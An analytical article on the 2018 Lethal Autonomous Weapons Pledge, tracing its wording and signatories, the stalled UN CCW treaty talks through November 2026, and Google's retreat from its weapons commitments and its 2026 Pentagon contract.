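# The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and How It Held Up

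## What the pledge said, who signed it and what it was expected to do

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge is a public promise by AI researchers, companies and other organisations to have nothing to do with weapons that pick out and kill people on their own. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, announced it on 18 July 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, signed it, as did its three founders. Google rewrote its AI rules in 2025 and agreed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. People now disagree about whether the pledge was broken, was kept or never committed its signatories to much, and much of that disagreement stems from its wording.

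A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Experts disagree about exactly which weapons qualify. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and later wrote the book *Army of None*, defines autonomy by what a weapon does, regardless of how intelligent it is. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he called a weapon autonomous if it can search for targets, identify them, decide whether to attack and carry out the attack, all by itself. A homing torpedo doesn't qualify, because the crew that fires it already knows a ship is there and the torpedo only steers towards it. The Israeli Harpy drone does, because it searches an area for something to hit. Its targets are radars, not people, although it will probably kill anyone standing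 next to one, so even the best example then in service was a borderline case of a "lethal" autonomous weapon.

### The text, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is three paragraphs long and has fewer than 300 words. It opens by conceding that AI will play a growing part in military systems and that people need to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The signatories objected to one use of military AI rather than to military AI as such, stating that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine.

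The pledge's moral argument is that machines should not make decisions to kill for which "others – or nobody" will be culpable. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, explained the concern in the podcast. To convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors have to show intent. A commander who sends out an autonomous system may not know exactly what it will do, and does not need to know. If it destroys a village, the commander can deny having intended that, even if that was the hope, and nobody can put the machine on trial. Asaro concluded that such weapons would make war crimes easier to commit and harder to punish. Better aim would make such cases rarer but would not close the gap in responsibility.

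The pragmatic argument is about stability. An attacker who wants to kill people normally has to put soldiers at risk and make an effort, and can often be identified afterwards. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would remove the risk, the "attributability" and the difficulty. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a member of FLI, told Gizmodo that this made them the "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales and one of the pledge's main organisers, added in the podcast that a captured weapon would not reveal who had launched it and that there would be no radio signal to trace back to a base.

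The signatories also warned of an arms race that a single group could start and that the world had no institutions to manage. They gave this as one difference between autonomous weapons and nuclear, chemical and biological ones. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was less careful at the launch, calling AI weapons just as "disgusting and destabilizing" as biological ones and saying that the world should treat both alike. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If autonomous weapons really are that different, the success of the ban on biological weapons is weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work.

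The last paragraph calls on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Since such laws do not yet exist, the signatories promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They also ask technology companies, leaders and everyone else to join them.

The meaning of "participate" is fairly clear. An engineer who writes the targeting code for such a weapon participates in its development. "Support" is less clear. It might cover a cloud company when an army trains the weapon's software on its servers, a laboratory whose parent company sells the laboratory's model to a defence ministry, or a researcher who publishes a good tracking algorithm. The pledge contains no definition that would settle any of these cases. One signatory, the Lancaster University professor Lucy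 Suchman, read a demanding set of duties into the pledge, but nobody else had to accept her reading.

The pledge also has no end date, and its remark about laws "currently being absent" leaves it unclear whether the promise lapses once such laws exist. It requires no monitoring or reporting, and signatories who break it face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

FLI's press release filled one of the gaps in the pledge by defining lethal autonomous weapons. In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), Conn described them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human "in-the-loop", meaning that no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. Conn excluded the drones of the day, because people controlled them, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing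 a human. Neither exclusion appears in the pledge itself, which describes weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". On its face, that wording would cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

The press release gives the narrower and more sensible reading. Under it, a signatory may still build a great deal for an army. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* pointed out that the pledge did not keep DeepMind from military work, or even from using a neural network like AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, to classify images. Anyone who wanted to promise more had to do so separately. In a statement that Conn included in *About the LAWS Pledge* (2018), the AI company Lucid ruled out any use of its AI for weaponry.

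### Who signed

At the launch, Conn counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries, as signatories. By the end of that month, over 220 companies and organisations and over 2,800 individuals had signed. FLI's page showed 5,218 signatures on 14 April 2026, so more than half of them had come within two weeks of the announcement.

The organisations that signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* include Google DeepMind, which is listed first, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. FLI called the organisations "AI-related", but the list also came to include the Sisters of St. Francis and a firm of architects. The individual signatories include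 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Elon Musk, who also sat on FLI's board, according to *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018); and some of the best-known academics in the field, such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Google's subsidiary DeepMind is on the list of organisations that signed, but Google, its parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook are not. At least 22 Google employees signed as individuals, including Jeff Dean, then the company's head of AI research, and Jay Yagnik, a vice president at Google AI. Elon Musk also signed as an individual, and his companies SpaceX and Tesla are not on the list. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who signed, told CNNMoney (2018) that he hoped major companies would add their names or at least follow Google, whose AI principles, published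 a month earlier, ruled out weapons work.

In the 2018 pledge, signatories for the first time made a promise about their own conduct. Two earlier open letters had asked others to act. Walsh describes helping to bring about both in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*. The first, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In the second, from 2017, founders of AI and robotics companies, including Musk and Suleyman, implored the UN "to find a way to protect us all", as the Future of Life Institute reported.

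### How supporters expected it to work

The pledge's supporters thought it might matter in several ways, even though a promise by 2,400 people does not stop a government from building lethal autonomous weapons. Any of these ways could fail while the others worked.

Bengio expected the pledge to work through shame, as he thought it had with landmines. He told the Guardian, in an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge Aimed at Averting 'Dystopian Future'* (2018), that the United States never signed the treaty banning landmines, and yet "American companies have stopped building land mines." On this view, stigma affects manufacturers even in countries that reject the treaty. The precedent is encouraging, but Bengio credited "international treaties and public shaming" together, and in 2018 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons. Scharre also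 pointed out that landmines were maiming people every day when campaigners took them up, whereas autonomous weapons were still mostly hypothetical and sounded to many people like science fiction. That makes it hard to shame companies for building them. Scharre recalled trying to explain to someone in a break room at CNN that some AI scientists had written a letter saying they weren't going to build killer robots.

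Walsh conceded, in remarks carried by Future Timeline (2018), that no one can stop a determined person from building an autonomous weapon, just as no one can stop a determined person from making a chemical one. But he suggested that arms companies not selling such weapons openly may be enough to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. That goal is modest and reasonable, though the big arms companies did not sign. Among the prominent signatories, Clearpath was the closest to a big arms company. According to Asaro, it was the largest supplier of robots to the Canadian military, and its engineers had organised to refuse to build autonomous weapons. Stopping open sales by the rest of the trade required export rules or a treaty. CNNMoney reported that Israel had already sold China, India, Chile and others drones that attack radar installations autonomously.

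The pledge could also limit the supply of labour. Asaro said the Pentagon struggled to hire AI specialists because technology companies paid salaries that no government could match, so it gained access to their skills through contracts with those companies. If enough specialists refuse, the work slows down or gets worse. Supporters could point to Google, which had just decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a project that used AI to analyse drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In an article on a similar protest at Microsoft, War on the Rocks observed that technology employees have this influence because their skills are scarce. The same article shows that executives could resist such pressure, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did when he said that the company would make all its technology available to the military, "full stop".

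Even if signatories held firm in their refusal, they would withhold less than it seems. Walsh said in the podcast that the algorithms a self-driving car uses to identify, track and avoid pedestrians are pretty much the ones a drone would use to identify, track and kill combatants. Signatories went on publishing computer vision research, which the pledge allowed. They could withhold only their own help in turning that research into weapons.

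Finally, the pledge was expected to influence governments. States were due to meet in August 2018 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. Conn wrote that the signatories hoped their commitment would encourage lawmakers to make one of their own. At the time, 26 countries backed some kind of ban, although China, the most powerful of them, wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons and not their development. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, thought the pledge sent states "a very powerful message" that the people who make the technology were not going to wait for regulation and expected governments to do the same.

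### The KAIST boycott

Supporters could also point to a successful boycott threat in the spring of 2018. In February the South Korean university KAIST had opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre was working on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines equipped with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. Walsh organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), in which 56 researchers from around the world threatened to break off contact with the university.

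Shin responded within days that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and promised that it would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Taipei Times, 2018). Walsh called the quick response a success, and the researchers dropped the boycott.

The centre stayed open after the boycott. KAIST said it would work on command and control systems, navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. An army can use all of these, and any autonomous weapon needs the last. Park, in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (2018), described the project with Hanwha as developing AI for military weapons, and the Korea Times ran the report under the subheading "Despite controversy, KAIST vows to develop 'AI weapons'". If Shin was telling the truth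 about KAIST's intentions, the boycott secured a promise not to do something that nobody there had planned to do. The promise still has some value because it was public, so critics can hold the university to it.

KAIST is better evidence for boycotts than for pledges, though. The researchers made a specific demand of one institution and could penalize it themselves, since a research university depends on its foreign contacts. The pledge's signatories had no such target and threatened nobody, and the governments they most wanted to influence did not need their goodwill the way a university does.

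### Scharre's objections

Scharre doubted from the first day that the pledge would do much. He told CNNMoney that it might have some effect on the August meeting, but "I don't think it will materially change how major powers" such as the United States, China and Russia approach AI. He told The Verge, whose report MacSurfer (2018) reposted, that it was unlikely to affect international policy. In the podcast, he explained his doubts by pointing to past attempts to ban weapons. Great powers drove most of them, usually because they feared that a rival would gain an unfair advantage. Humanitarian campaigns by outsiders are the recent exception, and they worked on landmines and cluster munitions, where everyone could see the harm.

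He also thought that the researchers were putting their effort in the wrong place. He told The Verge that there was a lack of "sustained engagement from AI researchers in explaining to policymakers why they are concerned". A month later, in an interview with Knight (2018), *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military*, he again said that opting out was not enough and that experts should help officers and officials understand what AI systems cannot do. This criticism is unfair to Walsh, who has spoken at half a dozen UN meetings on the subject, but it is probably right about most of the other 2,400 signatories, since signing took a minute and required no further work.

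The objection most relevant to later events was about what the pledge covered. Scharre said that most governments already agreed with its main promise, and that at least 30 countries already had supervised autonomous weapons to shoot down rockets and missiles, which the press release allowed. He said "the real debate is in the middle space" between those defensive systems and machines that roam about hunting people, and he found the press release "somewhat ambiguous" there. He had faced the same problem at the Pentagon when he tried to turn the idea that humans should choose the targets into instructions for engineers. A person who spots a tank and sends a missile to search one square kilometre there for one minute is in control, but a person whose missile searches a thousand kilometres for eight hours is not. Control is lost somewhere between the two, with no obvious cutoff.

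Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered such complaints by saying that in treaty-making the detailed definition generally comes last, and states can agree on the principle first. That is a fair defense of a treaty, but it doesn't work for a pledge, because a pledge takes effect the day somebody signs it.

The Verge's report gave the in-between example of a gun turret that picks out people but leaves the firing to a human who rubber-stamps its choices. Suppose such a turret guards a border. Its software classifies a person on camera as an armed intruder, the gun turns towards them, and a prompt appears for the operator to approve. An operator who has a minute to look, a clear picture and a habit of sometimes refusing is making a decision. Now suppose the prompts arrive every few seconds, the picture is blurred, and the operator has approved every one for a month. The turret still meets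 the press release's test, since a person makes the final decision to authorise force. Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and runs the campaign group Article 36, would say the operator has lost control, because in his view someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon.

The pledge's moral argument supports Moyes's view. If the turret kills a farmer, the operator will be culpable despite having had only three seconds and a smudge to go on, which looks very like the case in which "others" take the blame for a machine's decision. If the turret instead fired unless the operator stopped it in time, the operator would have human oversight, meaning the ability to supervise the weapon and halt it, but would no longer decide on each attack. The turret would then be a lethal autonomous weapon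 even by the press release's definition. The recognition software may be identical in every version. An engineer who supplied it for the turret with the inattentive operator has kept the promise under the press release's definition, but has arguably broken it under the pledge's own central sentence.

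## Whether governments followed

Eight years after the pledge, states have not agreed even to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Most governments say they want binding rules, but they do not have them, largely because of how the forum where they meet makes decisions.

### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or harms people indiscriminately. It has five protocols. The most recent, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

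The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a decision. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could avoid being bound by letting the others write one and declining to join. But the consensus rule also lets Russia keep them from setting a standard in the CCW by which people would judge Russian weapons too.

A ban is possible under the consensus rule, since the same forum banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995. Human Rights Watch described a campaign for that ban by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as particularly effective. The campaign showed photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no such pictures in 2018.

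Article 8 of the convention also allows a majority of the parties, 65 or more, to have a negotiating conference convened without consensus, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 parties in favour of negotiating on the text drafted by the CCW's experts, so there may already be enough votes. But a state that wants Russia and the United States to take part may see little point in negotiating without them.

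### From talks to a text

The talks began before the pledge. The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, and the signatories hoped to influence its meeting of 27 to 31 August 2018. Nearly every delegation there affirmed that humans should keep ultimate control over weapons, but the only next step they agreed on was more talks in 2019, according to Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Russia and the United States argued against any new measures.

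In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This is close to the pledge's moral argument, but the principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon. The December 2021 review conference also ended without a mandate to negotiate, and the parties extended the expert talks again.

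In November 2023 governments finally asked the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. When he presented it a week later, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the UN's machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that the laws of war apply to it, require "control and human judgment" in its use, and list measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

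Delegations reached consensus by weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Brazil's delegate listed what had been removed: the need for the weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, and the clear language on prohibitions. The loss of predictability is serious, because the control that the text requires means little without it. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) blames the American and Russian representatives and quotes a person familiar with the talks, who describes "death by a thousand paper cuts".

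Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto, though its resolutions do not bind the CCW. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025 Austria and 20 other states sponsored a third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025). It won 156 votes in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. The resolution urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text calling on the parties to "advance to negotiations".

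Committee and Assembly vote counts are not quite comparable, and in any case support had little room to grow from the start. The demands grew firmer, and the United States changed sides. It did not vote against the resolutions in the Assembly in 2023 and 2024, but in October 2026 it voted no, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days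 in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol.

On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto, according to a Politico account relayed in Stanciuc's *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing.

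The parties reached a deal at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The experts are to report back in 2028. The instrument may be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that she urged countries to start work as early as Monday on the strongest possible instrument. In a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal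 consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument".

Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". FLI's Max Tegmark said states had agreed that it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Tegmark's comment understates the change in wording. Since 2023 the experts had been working on elements of a possible instrument, and now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. This is some progress, but unlike a negotiating mandate, the new one does not commit states to drafting a treaty. Every sentence of the draft will also need the consent of the two governments that fought hardest against binding rules, so the campaigners' reading seems closer to the truth.

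### The case against a new treaty

At the September meeting, the delegate from Russia, which opposes a treaty, said that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI. He said that human control is an important part of complying with those laws, and that each state should choose its own form of control. He saw no convincing arguments for pre-emptive bans or restrictions, and expected the weapons to reduce the harm that war does.

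The American delegate said that the experts had not had time to agree on how existing law applies to the weapons, or on when a modified system needs a new legal review, and that the technology and military practice were both changing quickly. The delegate wanted a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, under which states would also compare how they comply with the law. India's delegate warned against stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

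Singapore, which does not oppose a treaty in principle, made probably the best argument against adopting one now. Its delegate accepted that many see binding rules as the gold standard, but said such rules would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join.

Bengio's point about landmines and American manufacturers partly answers Singapore. The Russian argument that existing law is enough has a different weakness. If it is enough, states should have no objection to restating it, yet Brazil's delegate said that the September text fell short of recognising an existing rule, the prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited.

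### 26 states and 130 states

A popular but misleading way to show progress is to compare the 26 states that backed some kind of ban in 2018 with the 130 that Automated Decision Research, a monitor linked to the campaign, lists as now supporting a legally binding instrument. The two figures measure different things, because a state can favour a binding treaty that bans a few autonomous weapons and only regulates the rest, as many of the 130 do.

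A Human Rights Watch report of August 2018 put the number of states supporting a pre-emptive ban at 26 and the number calling for a legally binding instrument at more than 100. The second figure is the right baseline, so support grew from over 100 to 130 in eight years. Even that may overstate the growth, since the 130 includes every state that has expressed support at any time since the monitoring began. Stop Killer Robots' own count halfway through the review conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was lower.

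The number of states that say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text has grown faster, from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026. However, these states were endorsing drafts from before the last round of cuts, and some have never explicitly asked for a binding treaty.

### Weapons in use and money spent

The case for urgency depends on whether anyone is already using such weapons, and the sources seem to contradict one another. The ICRC told diplomats in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". NPR reported in November that humans still control the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, "albeit very remotely".

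Both can be right, because the ICRC counts any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, and the targets need not be people. Radar-hunting drones like the Harpy and guns that shoot down missiles fit that description, and armies have had them for years. There is much less evidence for the use of weapons that choose human targets, which are a narrower category. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed "in some select instances", but not widely. Campaigners name Ukraine and Gaza as places where armies have tested or used them, and Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that Kargu-2 drones sent against retreating fighters in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody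 that way.

These claims vary in strength, and none is confirmed. Confirmation will be hard to get because the same drone may be able to strike with or without an operator's approval, and the wreckage looks the same either way. Investigators would need the software logs or the crew's testimony, which armies rarely hand over. The high death toll from drones doesn't show that any of them acted autonomously. The UN attributed 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but that figure includes drones flown by people.

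It is similarly hard to tell how much the United States spends on weapons that would choose their own human targets. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, but that category includes uncrewed ships, aircraft and software of many kinds. The Pentagon also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command that October and signed contracts with AI companies. The United States is investing heavily in the technology from which such weapons could be built, which helps explain why it prefers guidelines to a treaty.

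### Whether the pledge changed any state's position

No government appears to have credited the pledge with changing its position. At the September 2026 meeting, Austria, Panama and Cuba all cited the joint appeal by Guterres and the president of the ICRC for a treaty, but none of them mentioned the pledge.

The pledge may have influenced governments indirectly. Many treaties on the conduct of war contain the Martens Clause, under which "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that open letters and expert statements were better evidence of that conscience than opinion polls. The pledge gave campaigners another such statement to show diplomats. It may have persuaded some diplomats, but nobody has traced a particular decision to its influence.

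The order of events does not show that the pledge influenced governments. More than 100 states already wanted binding rules in the month FLI announced the pledge, so it cannot have persuaded them. The states that began to support rules later had also watched the war in Ukraine, seen drones become cheap and common, and heard from the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots for years. The American "no" of 2026 also came after the pledge, and reasoning from timing alone would make the pledge responsible for that too. Better evidence would be a minister who cited the pledge when announcing a new policy, or a government that changed its position after signatories in its own country lobbied it, while similar governments without such lobbying did not.

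## What Google changed in 2025 and agreed to in 2026

No treaty bans lethal autonomous weapons, so much depends on what companies refuse to sell to armies. Google has accepted limits on its military work several times since 2014. These limits differ in which weapons they cover and which part of the company they bind, so people who argue about whether Google broke its promise often have different promises in mind.

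### From the sale of DeepMind to the pledge

The first limit was a condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. According to Hassabis, Google agreed that none of the laboratory's technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". The quotation comes from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract. TIME describes the promise as covering military and surveillance uses. Either version was much broader than the pledge because it also covered unarmed military work.

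It was also a private arrangement, and DeepMind's leaders gradually lost the power to enforce it. TIME reported in 2024 that the independent ethics board they had hoped would govern the technology met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy. Their bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to military customers, including Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

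The company-wide policy came out of the protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) quotes the letter employees wrote in April 2018: "Google should not be in the business of war". A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition. On 1 June an executive reportedly told staff that Google would continue the work until the contract expired in 2019 but would not seek to extend it. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and Palantir took it over.

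Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles on 7 June 2018. They set out seven objectives and listed four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy". One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so. The others were technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights.

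The weapons clause covered more weapons than the pledge does, because it was not limited to autonomous ones. The principles ruled out a missile that a soldier aims and fires, since its purpose is to injure people, but the pledge does not. The principles also applied to all of Google. But the pledge is broader in one way. Its signatories promised not to "support" other people's autonomous weapons, whereas Google promised only not to design or deploy weapons itself.

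The word "principal" left a large gap, because nobody builds a language model mainly to injure people, even if an army later uses it for that. The principles did not exempt such models outright, but Google said it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or developing custom ones. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, search and rescue and many other areas. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the rules. By April 2024, Google was warning under the list of exclusions that "this list may evolve".

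DeepMind signed the pledge about six weeks after the principles came out. Signing required little of DeepMind at that point, since its parent had already ruled out a wider class of weapons, but it did add a promise that Google could not edit.

DeepMind's management was still giving similar assurances in 2024. That May, nearly 200 of its workers, about 5% of the total, signed a letter asking it to end military access to its technology. In June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers, according to meeting notes reviewed by TIME. Several Google workers had told the magazine that the company could see little of what government customers did with its services, which would make those terms hard to enforce.

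### The revision of 4 February 2025

Eight months later, Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue. *AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. None of them includes a forbidden use. The closest it comes to a limit is a commitment to "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google also says it will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

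Google already applied that last test to harmful technology in general in 2018, but it separately ruled out weapons, whatever their benefits. In 2025 it dropped the weapons ban and kept the test, so it now weighs weapons projects the same way as other projects.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave their reasons in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

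There is a decent argument for the change. The 2018 rule barred Google from helping with any weapon meant to injure people, even one under close human control and used by a democracy that had been invaded. Anyone who thinks such a country deserves good weapons has a reason to want the rule removed.

But Hassabis and Manyika did not make this argument, and their post never mentions weapons. When AFP asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Hassabis and Manyika's reasons support closer work with democratic governments, much of which the old principles already allowed. They don't explain why Google dropped the ban instead of narrowing it to, say, autonomous weapons. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, similarly replies that cooperating with democracies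 against China does not oblige a company to accept "every demand Trump makes". Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'*, saw the revision as a sign of the company's "guile" and noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

Days after the post, Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). If racing makes the technology dangerous, a race is an odd reason to have fewer fixed rules, even for someone who regrets the race but still wants their own side to win.

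Hassabis also denied that much had changed. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), and in a later interview he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the announcement and the denial could not both be true. Turner is plainly right that the text changed. Hassabis may have meant that he would judge each project as he had before, but outsiders can't check his intentions the way they could check whether Google followed a published rule.

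### The contract of April 2026

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for military use, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). That December, the Pentagon launched an internal AI service that ran on Google's Gemini models on unclassified systems. On 27 April 2026, Google signed an amendment extending access to classified work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The armed forces do much of their mission planning and weapons targeting on classified networks.

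Neither side has published the contract. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Google for a copy in July, and in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release its terms for classified networks. The known wording comes from the technology news site The Information, as quoted in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried. Reuters could not verify the quotations. However, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source separately confirmed the central term to Axios, and Google's statements resemble the passage on weapons.

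The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that, "without appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which includes selecting targets, and that it is not intended for either purpose. Google has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

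Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, explained in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* why the second of those terms isn't binding. Contracts create duties with words such as "shall not" or "will not", whereas "should not" only expresses a wish. The Pentagon could therefore use Gemini in an autonomous weapon without breaching the agreement.

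Even with a stronger verb, the sentence would apply only to weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the known text does not define "appropriate". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University pointed out, in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, that the phrase does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Oversight without that person would fall short of the pledge.

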